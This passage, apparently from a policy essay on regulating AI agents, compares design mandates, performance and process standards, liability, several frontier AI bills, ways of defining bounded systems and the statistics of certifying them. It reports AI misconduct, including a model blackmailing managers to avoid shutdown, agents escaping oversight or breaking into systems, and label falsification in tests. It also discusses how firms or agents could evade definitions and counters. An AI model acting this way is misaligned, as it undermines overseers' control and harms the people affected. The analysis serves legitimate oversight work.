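Reed and colleagues accept that most human activities have no agreed performance metrics, though some do, such as reading medical scans. Where metrics are missing, people judge their peers, as when doctors assess whether another doctor acted competently. Reed and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. The UK already uses a similar test for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the principles for approving vehicles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

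Regulators could apply this proposal now, but it judges decisions by their quality, regardless of who made them. An autonomous payments assistant would pass if it made fewer mistakes than a clerk. Reed and colleagues also argue that firms already accept the risk of an employee going rogue and will have to accept the same from AI. That comparison understates the risk from AI. A rogue employee usually harms only one firm, but the paper warns elsewhere that agents built on similar models may all behave alike, so many firms could suffer the same failure at once.

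A better reply from supporters of performance standards is that staying within authority is often easier to measure than doing a job well. A regulator can count how often an agent exceeded its budget, opened a file without permission or issued a decision without a required signature, even without knowing the right way to allocate housing assistance. These counts would measure boundedness, at least for written limits. They would be reliable only if the logs were complete and, in tests before release, only if the agent behaved as it would in use.

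Some harmful conduct breaks no written limit. Gardhouse and colleagues describe another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude worked in a simulated company and had access to its emails. Claude read that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the plan. It had permission to read the emails, so a count of forbidden file accesses would have missed the blackmail. A rule against harming the company's interests would have covered it, but an inspector would then have to judge each action in context rather than simply count violations.

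Reed and colleagues conclude that reviewing decisions afterwards is not enough for agents that handle personal data. They argue that a firm must also use technical means to restrict what the agent can process, so that it cannot make decisions beyond the limits the firm expects. A regulator who took this view would add a loose design mandate to the performance standard.

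## The case for regulating the developer's process, or relying on liability

A regulator has to know which design works before it can prescribe one, and it has to be able to measure the result before it can set a performance standard. Supporters of process standards think that for most AI systems a regulator can do neither. They would require the developer to find the risks and choose the safeguards, and the regulator to check that the developer did this properly. Supporters of liability would leave those steps entirely to the developer and make it pay for the harm it causes.

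### Where process standards fit

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output. A design mandate regulates how the firm acts, a performance standard regulates its output, and a process standard regulates its planning. Coglianese and Lazer favour regulating planning when outputs are hard to measure and firms differ from one another or change from year to year, because the government then has to draw on what the firms know.

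American meat inspectors, for example, used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive, and plants differ too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore began requiring each plant to identify the points in its own process where it could control a hazard, set a limit at each point, monitor the limits and correct any breach.

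Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), apply the argument to AI. AI systems differ in their structure, training data and purpose, and developers change them constantly. A "guardrail", meaning a fixed rule about design or results, depends on the regulator knowing in advance where the danger lies. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and it could prevent the developer from finding out that it does. They would instead require a "leash", under which the firm may experiment but must have people oversee the system throughout its development and use. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese doubts that regulators setting performance standards can often define "safe enough" in terms they could monitor.

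Coglianese and Crum allow some exceptions. An AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, and a regulator could reasonably require chatbots to give details of a crisis line when asked about self-harm. A limit on autonomy might be another exception. The US rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and they use broadly similar methods. A rule that no agent may change its own permissions could therefore suit all of these companies. A rule listing the actions that need a person's approval would be harder to write, because a payments assistant and a coding assistant need different lists, and both lists would soon be out of date.

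### What the developer has to do

Under a process standard, the company that builds the bank's payments assistant would start by listing the ways the assistant could cause harm. The assistant might misread an amount, obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice, or find a credential it was never meant to have. The company would then write a plan that assigns a safeguard to each risk and names the staff responsible. It would test the safeguards, partly through red-teaming, and keep records of the results and of any later incidents. An auditor would compare the records with the plan. The company would then revise the plan and repeat the process, especially if it replaced the model.

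An outside audit of a company's plan can reveal risks the company missed. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night.

None of these steps requires the company to include an approval gate. It may decide that software that flags unusual payments is enough. Even if its own analysis favours a gate, it has a reason not to build one, which Coglianese and Lazer explain with a model. A firm first decides whether to pay the cost of planning, C, and then whether to carry out the plan, which brings it a payoff, M. Without regulation, the firm plans only if the expected payoff, E(M), is greater than C, and it carries out the plan only if M turns out to be positive.

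Sometimes the regulator only has to make firms plan. Massachusetts requires users of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but does not require them to act on what they find. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of these saved money. A bounded design usually costs money, so M is negative and the regulator has to make firms carry out their plans as well as draw them up.

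Enforcing only the plan can discourage a firm from planning thoroughly. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that a study will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, so it would pay up to $100,000 for the study. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the study's expected payoff falls to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not doing it. An AI developer who suspected that a risk analysis would recommend approval gates for its best-selling agent would have the same reason to make the analysis less thorough.

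Some evidence suggests that process standards work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to plan for safety. Coglianese cautions in his essay that the long-term evidence is less clear, and that firms may start out diligently but end up merely filling in forms.

### What frontier AI law requires

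Most law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, sets process standards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). These include how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it reduces the danger, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

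SB 53 could therefore make a bounded design compulsory for a developer that had promised one. If a company stated in its framework that its agents would never spend money without a person's approval, it would have to keep that promise. But it could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Other laws and bills follow much the same pattern. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, imposes similar duties (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. In Europe, a code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Developers that do not sign it, such as Meta, must show in another way that they comply.

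The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte, would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

| Law or bill | Status | Main duties | Outside check | Would it oblige a developer to choose a bounded design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
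| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No compulsory audit | No, unless the developer has promised one in its framework |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | As in California, with a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No compulsory audit | No, for the same reason as in California |
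| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Publish a framework and reports on new models; report incidents; let staff raise concerns anonymously | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No; the auditor checks compliance with the framework requirements |
| EU code of practice | Enforcement due from August 2026 | Assess and manage four kinds of risk, including loss of control; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Independent evaluators for new models, unless similar to a safe one | No; the developer must guard against a model copying itself out, but chooses how |
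| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Annual compliance audit; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers | Not in its framework duties, though the minimum requirements are still to be written |
| Anthropic's draft | Unpublished draft | Test models; publish safety plans and reports on new models; report major incidents | Registered evaluators review developers and their models regularly | No such duty in Baker Botts' summary; a judge could halt a model that posed an extreme, near-term risk |

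Two of these come closer to boundedness than the others. One, in Anthropic's draft, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model's release or use. It could ask only if the model posed a foreseeable danger, in the near future, of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's own escape from control. This would stop the most dangerous models, but it would not require developers to limit the autonomy of any others.

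Under the FRONTIER Act, a possible cyberattack by a model counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model would act "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention" and could cause harm on a similar scale. A developer could therefore remove this risk with an approval gate. But it could also reduce the risk in some other way, and the bill accepts a risk if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion and a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage would pass, because its expected damage is only $100 billion. It would pass even if a gate could eliminate most of the danger at little cost, since the test does not compare the model with a safer version of itself.

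### The objection that firms write their own rules

The main objection to these laws is that they let companies decide what to promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, made this argument in a letter to US Senate leaders on 16 September. They wrote that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety, and cited the incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped oversight. They want the government to set binding standards, require independent audits, and let states go further than Congress.

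Defenders of process standards can reply that a published framework binds the company. The law firm Davis Polk points out that SB 53 requires developers to comply with the practices they describe, so it is more than a disclosure law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works.

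An audit can show whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether the framework is strong enough. If the framework allows agents to act without approval, the developer can pass the audit and its agents will still act without approval. American food regulation had the same problem. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its food safety plan, not whether the plan was any good. In 2002, officials in the department's two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year, and in about half of these visits the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply.

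The penalties are also small. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, and a much smaller share for the leading laboratories. A developer might find it cheaper to pay several fines than to keep a costly promise. In Illinois and New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so a person harmed by a broken promise cannot sue under it.

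The FRONTIER Act partly meets the objection. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, licensed verifiers would assess whether the framework itself is adequate. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private auditors probably have an incentive to please their clients by being lenient. To counter this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This threat works better for frequent failures than for rare catastrophes, since a verifier could be lenient for years before a catastrophe happened.

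The federal minimum requirements could do more, because the government would write them. They could require every framework to list the actions an agent may take without approval, or to include a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. More specific requirements would be easier to enforce, but they would make the process standard more like a design mandate and give up some of the flexibility that justified it.

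Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, which is close to what the coalition wants. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, but it would not require developers to keep a person in charge of that work.

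### Making the developer pay

Liability would avoid the argument over who writes the plan, because a company that causes harm would have to pay whether or not it had followed one. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), companies that build agents and businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack into other systems. Existing hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

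A company could avoid this liability by selling a tool-only system, which cannot connect to anyone else's computers. It could also keep the agent and monitor it more closely, or keep it unchanged and accept the risk. Builders can also pass some of the cost on to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. That weakens the provider's incentive to build safer agents, although customers who expect to pay for the mistakes may ask for approval gates.

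US product law has a test that bears more directly on the choice of design. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, set it out in 1998 in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person normally has to prove that such an alternative existed, and the court weighs its benefits against its costs and any loss of usefulness. Some states use other tests, such as whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect. It is also unsettled whether AI systems legally count as products, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed.

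Suppose one company sells pharmacies an AI assistant that dispenses repeat prescriptions by itself, and another sells one that waits for a pharmacist to approve each prescription. If the autonomous assistant gives a patient the wrong drug, the patient can cite the other product as proof that a safer design was available. Suppose also that a pharmacist's check costs $1 and would catch every mistake, and that the autonomous assistant makes one harmful mistake per 10,000 prescriptions, each causing $50,000 of damage. Then $10,000 of checking would prevent $50,000 of harm, and a court could well find the autonomous design defective. The bounded product would then become the benchmark for the whole market without a law requiring it.

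This benchmark weakens as models improve. If the assistant makes a harmful mistake only once in 100,000 prescriptions, preventing the same $50,000 of harm costs $100,000, and the seller of the autonomous version has the better argument. The test also depends on a workable alternative, and the patient will find it much harder to prove that one was feasible if nobody has built a bounded system that does the same job. Product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so a bank customer who only lost money would usually have to bring a different kind of claim.

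Liability is weakest against the disasters that most worry supporters of design mandates. A company can lose no more than it owns. If it has $10 billion, and its agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year but the company's expected payment is only $10 million. It would refuse to spend $50 million a year on a bounded design that removed the risk, even though the expected harm prevented would be twenty times the cost. Compulsory insurance, which Khanna's plan includes, would raise the amount available, but no insurer could cover a loss of control that killed millions of people.

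Victims also have to find out who harmed them. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public library of software, to suspend new registrations. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating the link. A company that doubts anyone will trace an attack to its agents has less reason to pay for limits on them.

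Some litigants are already asking courts to prevent further harm. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, and wants a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". Granting the injunction would in effect impose a process standard on one company, and someone would still have to decide which guardrails were good enough.

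## Whether a law can define a bounded system

A judge who ordered OpenAI to adopt approved guardrails could settle what the order meant for that company. A statute has to define its terms for everybody in advance, though some rules need less precision than others. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, a court would decide after a break-in whether the software responsible was an agent. A performance standard needs a definition of an unauthorised action. A design mandate needs the most exact definition because it makes some products illegal before they have harmed anyone, so developers have to know whether a product is legal before they build it.

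Legislators could define a bounded system by how the developer trained the model, what software surrounds the model, what the system has permission to do, or how much the system does before a person steps in. The choice determines who has to comply.

### Defining it by training

A legislature that accepted Cohen and colleagues' argument about reward might forbid reinforcement learning on tasks of more than, say, 50 steps. Only the companies that train models would have to comply. The ban would cover any model trained this way, even one used only in a chatbot that can only answer questions.

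The legislature would have to define a step. If every word a model writes counts as a step, the rule bans many systems that only answer questions, because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers a hard mathematical question. If only tool use counts, a developer can train a model to plan by giving it long written puzzles, and add the tools afterwards.

Developers could also get similar abilities without the forbidden training. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research describes an agent that searches possible steps for a good sequence, then retrains its model to produce the whole sequence at once. A developer could also train a new model to imitate an older agent from its records. And a model that has never trained on a long task can still carry one out if a program repeatedly prompts it for the next step.

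Even so, this definition fits Cohen and colleagues' worry best, because they think the danger comes from the goals a model acquires in training. The definition would work only if an inspector could find out how the developer trained the model.

### Defining it by the scaffold

A law could instead define an agent as a system whose scaffold has tools, a memory that lasts between turns, and a loop that runs the model until the task is done. Whoever assembles the product would have to comply. That might be the model's developer, a bank, or a single programmer, so the regulator would have to supervise thousands of firms and people instead of a handful.

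Cihon and colleagues proposed in 2025 to score an agent's autonomy by inspecting its code. An inspector could read the payments assistant's code without running it and might find that the loop stops after ten turns and that the program asks for approval before it sends money. But the limit of ten might be a setting that the bank can change to ten thousand after the inspection.

These features are also a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. Safin and Balta describe an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings on an internal dashboard. It has tools and runs with almost no supervision, but it cannot change any official record. Another of their examples carries out every step of a procurement and writes to official records. A definition based on tools and loops would put both in the same class. Developers could avoid the definition by removing one of the listed features.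 For instance, a program with no lasting memory could instead paste a record of its earlier steps into each new request.

### Defining it by permissions

The design mandate barred the payments assistant from holding any credential that releases money. This defines the system by its permissions, and the bank would have to comply because it issues the credentials. The company that trained the model may not know the bank exists.

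Safin and Balta offer a scale that a legislature could adapt. They sort systems into five levels of agency:

1. The system only reasons about the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as creating a draft record.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

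A law could require a person's approval for everything at the fifth level. Officials would still have to decide which actions are hard to undo, and that can depend on the circumstances. For example, a draft payment is easy to cancel, but if the bank's software releases all drafts at midnight, the payment is hard to undo after that. Safin and Balta also count a new tool as adding agency only if it lets the system achieve more in its particular task. A designer who knows the task can apply this test, but a general-purpose assistant has no fixed task. A list of restricted actions would be easier to apply.

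A system can cause some harm without any restricted permission. A system that can only read web pages can leak a secret by writing it into the address of a page it requests. A system that only produces text can affect the world through the people who believe it. Osogami recounts how lawyers filed a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A system may also obtain access that nobody gave it, as the OpenAI models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. A definition based only on granted permissions would not have covered the access they gained.

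### Defining it by how far the system acts alone

Feng, McDonald and Zhang rank agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator commands each piece of work, an approver steps in only before important actions, and an observer monitors the agent and can interrupt it. A law could forbid agents from doing certain work at the observer level. But Safin and Balta, who adapt this scale, describe the approver as someone the agent consults before "consequential actions", so the law would still need to list those actions. A product can also change level during a job, for example if a tired user clicks a button that approves all further requests.

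Osogami instead proposes limiting an agent to T actions in a row before a person has to intervene. Regulators would start with a length that experience has shown to carry very low risk. Once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions were that safe, they would allow T. The developer or deployer would file a list of the actions the agent may take alone, the limit and how actions count towards it, and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The count could leave out internal reasoning and include only actions with an outside effect, such as calls to other software.

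This rule would cover an agent no matter how its developer had trained it. Osogami argues that limits on training computation miss agents that gain much of their ability from computation while they run. A count also does not require observing the state of the whole world, unlike earlier methods for limiting an agent's side effects.

The evidence would be hard to supply, though. An agent with 20 permitted actions can carry out about 10 trillion (20¹⁰) different sequences of ten actions. A regulator could examine only a tiny sample and might well miss a rare dangerous sequence. The length of a sequence is also only a rough guide to its danger, as Osogami accepts, since one large payment can do more damage than a thousand web searches.

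The firm would also define its own unit of action. If the payments assistant has a single command that pays 500 suppliers, the bank could count all 500 payments as one action. Osogami expects firms to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work, which is why a regulator would have to check them. The paper also suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. It would be safer to have a separate program do the counting, because a capable planner might have a reason to tamper with its own counter.

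The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, uses looser wording. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes a system that works in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a clerk who looks at every fiftieth payment provides significant oversight. The definition also includes systems that learn from data, however closely people supervise them, so it could not separate bounded systems from others.

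### Four hard cases

The table applies each definition to four arrangements that a firm could easily set up. It assumes that the developer trained the models without the forbidden kind of reinforcement learning, and that the law restricts payments.

| Arrangement | Training | Scaffold | Permissions | Extent of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer puts a question-answering model in a loop | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the loop can make payments | Covered once it passes the limit |
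| Another program carries out a tool's drafts | Not covered | Covered only if both programs count as one system | Covered only if both programs count as one system | Covered only if the payments count as the tool's actions |
| One approval releases 1,000 payments | Not covered | Not covered if any approval step is enough | Not covered unless each payment needs its own approval | Covered if the limit is below 1,000 |
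| Several bounded systems work in a chain | Not covered | Covered only if the chain counts as one system | Covered only if the chain counts as one system | Covered only if somebody adds up all the actions |

In the first case, the developer sells a product that only answers questions, and the customer turns it into an agent. It makes sense to hold the customer responsible, but many customers will be small, anonymous or abroad. The law could also require the developer to look for signs of a loop, such as requests that arrive every few seconds and include the result of the previous answer. That would not help if the customer downloaded the model and ran it on its own computers.

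In the second case, the bank would replace its clerks with a script that releases every draft in the queue. The assistant would still hold no credential, and the script would contain no AI. An inspector who examined each separately would find nothing wrong, although together they make up the autonomous version of the assistant.

When a clerk gives a single approval for many actions, it matters what the clerk saw. A clerk who approves a list of 1,000 payees and amounts has at least had the chance to reject any of them. If the clerk approves an instruction to pay this month's invoices, the assistant chooses the payments afterwards. A law could therefore limit approval to actions whose details the person was shown at the time, although this would not ensure that the person read them.

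Chains of AI systems are the hardest case. Twenty systems with a limit of ten actions each could take 200 actions before a person saw any of them. Safin and Balta note that handing part of a job to another agent raises autonomy if a person used to do that part. Osogami proposes treating all the agents' actions as one connected graph and limiting its total size. A central program that directs the agents could track that size, but independent agents would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance. Rival firms may also refuse to share their records, and then none would know the total.

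A legislature could deal with most of these cases by defining the whole path from the model to the action. The rule might prohibit any listed action that follows from a model's output, through however many programs, unless a person has decided on that particular action. Whoever connected the output to the action would have to comply. This resembles the tightened performance standard for the bank, under which no payment may leave unless a clerk has decided on it.

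Such a rule needs a careful list of actions. If the list included blocking a bank card, the rule would forbid the fraud filters that block stolen cards within seconds, leaving customers worse off. The list would have to differ between industries, and it would not cover a model that does harm by persuading people. The rule also would not satisfy Cohen and colleagues, who want to stop developers from building certain planners at all. A law with both aims would need one definition based on training, for developers, and another based on actions, for the firms that use their models.

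The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both a chatbot and a fully autonomous assistant. Its heavier duties apply to certain uses that it classes as high-risk and to general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A bank that switched from the bounded assistant to the autonomous one would therefore not change category for that reason alone.

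### A ban that depends on performance tests

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate and the House in September 2026. The bill forbids a class of system outright, as a design mandate might, but it defines that class mostly by what a system can do. Someone would therefore have to test a system's abilities to find out whether it was legal.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. To apply the first, a regulator would need a list of domains and a human standard for each. If a system beats the average adult in 70 of 100 listed domains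 but the best expert in only 30, it would be illegal if the standard is the average adult but not if it is the best expert. A regulator testing for the second could not safely give the system a real opportunity to destroy or disempower humanity, which is the dilemma that led Cohen and colleagues to reject testing.

Small changes in wording would greatly change which systems the law covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a different definition from them, an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", with no mention of modification. The modification clause matters for the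 model in a loop, because adding a loop is an easy modification. If the law included that clause, testers would have to try a model with every scaffold a customer might plausibly build.

The bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that it says "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason considers it debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But it notes that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate such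 research and to hack into computers, another listed trait. On that description, the ban would cover models already in use.

Sanders and Casar might accept this result, since they also want to pause advanced development. Developers would still need to know what the bill covers, because anyone who recklessly breaks certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Even professional readers describe the bill differently. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running despite a shutdown attempt, whereas Reason treats the listed traits as precursors.

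None of this measures boundedness. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports Sanders's worry about a system that could "act independently of human control". But the ban, like the review in the American AI Security Act, would mostly select systems by capability, so it could cover a capable chatbot and miss a less capable agent that runs unsupervised. The ability to resist a shutdown comes closest to what Sanders fears, but a system that obeys every shutdown order can still act without approval until somebody gives one.

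The House bill defines the scope of its pause more clearly. The Standard reports that the pause would apply to systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. Developers can check whether the pause applies with a common estimate of training operations, cited by Osogami, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, or pieces of text, and by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which makes about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the threshold. The pause would therefore stop work on Llama 3.1 even if it were only a chatbot, but would allow a smaller model below the threshold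 to run as an agent.

Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. The present bill uses that term once without defining it, but Common Dreams explains it as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. If the skinny bill adopted that definition, a company might avoid the law by having one employee approve each new model, even if that employee understood little of the work.

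### Testing the definition before enacting it

A legislature could test a definition by having several independent assessors classify the same systems and comparing their answers. The sample should include loops, chains and systems built to evade the definition. The assessors should have the same documents and access as real inspectors would.

Simple percentages of agreement can mislead. Suppose two assessors each classify 90 of 100 systems as bounded, and they give the same answer for 84 systems. They would agree on about 82 by chance, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

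κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these assessors agreed little more than they would have by chance. They agreed that a system was unbounded in only two cases. The definition would not be good enough if a developer could go to prison based on such a classification.

Assessors can also agree on something irrelevant. If the law defined agents by 10²⁵ operations of training, they would all get the same answer, but it wouldn't show whether a person approves payments. So the legislature should also have engineers try to make each supposedly bounded system perform a restricted action without a person's decision, and count how often they succeed. It could then have the engineers split one program into two, or rename a tool, and ask the assessors to classify the system again. If the classification changes while the system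 can still do exactly the same things, firms will soon learn to make the same changes.

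## Whether behavioural tests can certify that a system is not an agent

A behavioural test judges a system only by what it does in response to chosen inputs and situations. For example, engineers might try to make a supposedly bounded system perform a restricted action. Regulators have good reason to like such tests, because they don't require access to the developer's code and a laboratory can run the same test on products built in very different ways. If the system never exceeded its authority during the test, the laboratory would issue a certificate, but its value would depend on what exactly the laboratory was certifying.

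### What a certificate could claim

Suppose a laboratory gives the bank's payments assistant 3,000 invented instructions, and the assistant never makes a payment without authority. The laboratory could certify any of the following:

- The assistant did not exceed its authority in the tests.
- The assistant will rarely exceed its authority when customers use it.
- The assistant has no disposition to pursue goals.

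To certify what happened in the tests, the laboratory needs complete logs and a precise statement of what the assistant was authorised to do. Even experienced testers can get that statement wrong. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking exercises on a simulated network and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. Some agents then acted against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol model took two of the unsanctioned actions, the instructions specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI lists this omission as a possible cause.

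To certify how the assistant will behave in use, the laboratory also needs many trials that resemble customers' requests. Certifying that the assistant has no disposition to pursue goals requires evidence about situations the laboratory never tried, including those in which breaking the rules would help the assistant most. Counting past actions cannot provide that evidence without some theory of what causes the behaviour.

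Compliance with a performance standard of one unauthorised payment in 100,000 depends only on how a system behaves in use. The ban on long-term planners concerns what the system is disposed to do, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests could ever establish this for a sufficiently capable system.

### What a clean series of trials proves

Suppose the assistant exceeds its authority in a fraction *p* of cases, and the trials are independent of one another. The probability that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the laboratory looks for the value of *p* at which a clean series would happen only one time in twenty:

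(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n*, or about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. At the bank's 10,000 instructions a day, the trials cannot rule out up to ten unauthorised payments a day, although the true number may be zero.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Unauthorised payments the bound allows |
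|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. The laboratory would then need about 470,000 trials, instead of 300,000, to show that the assistant meets a standard of one in 100,000.

These bounds hold only if the trials are independent. If the laboratory produced its 3,000 instructions by rewording 30 scenarios a hundred times each, and the assistant reacts to every version of a scenario in the same way, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10 per cent. The bounds also assume that the laboratory detects every violation. If its monitoring detects only 80 per cent of them, 3,000 clean trials count as 2,400, and the bound rises to 0.125 per cent.

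### When the trials do not resemble use

The trials must also resemble real use, because small differences can matter a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015 per cent on the rate of falsification. In the baseline runs, which lacked this explanation, it falsified labels in 17 out of 10,000, or 0.17 per cent, eleven times the bound. The bound was valid for the instructions Apollo had tested, but not for the same task without the explanation.

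A change of users can have a similar effect. After Claude lost money running Anthropic's office vending machine, the company tried again with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO". As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the machine did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A certificate based on the office trial would have misled people about how the system would behave at the newspaper.

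More trials do not help if they all omit the same kind of instruction. Suppose 1 per cent of the bank's instructions arrive as forwarded chains of emails, and the assistant exceeds its authority on half of these. If the laboratory's trials included no forwarded chains, it could run a million of them without seeing an unauthorised payment, while the assistant would make 50 a day at the bank.

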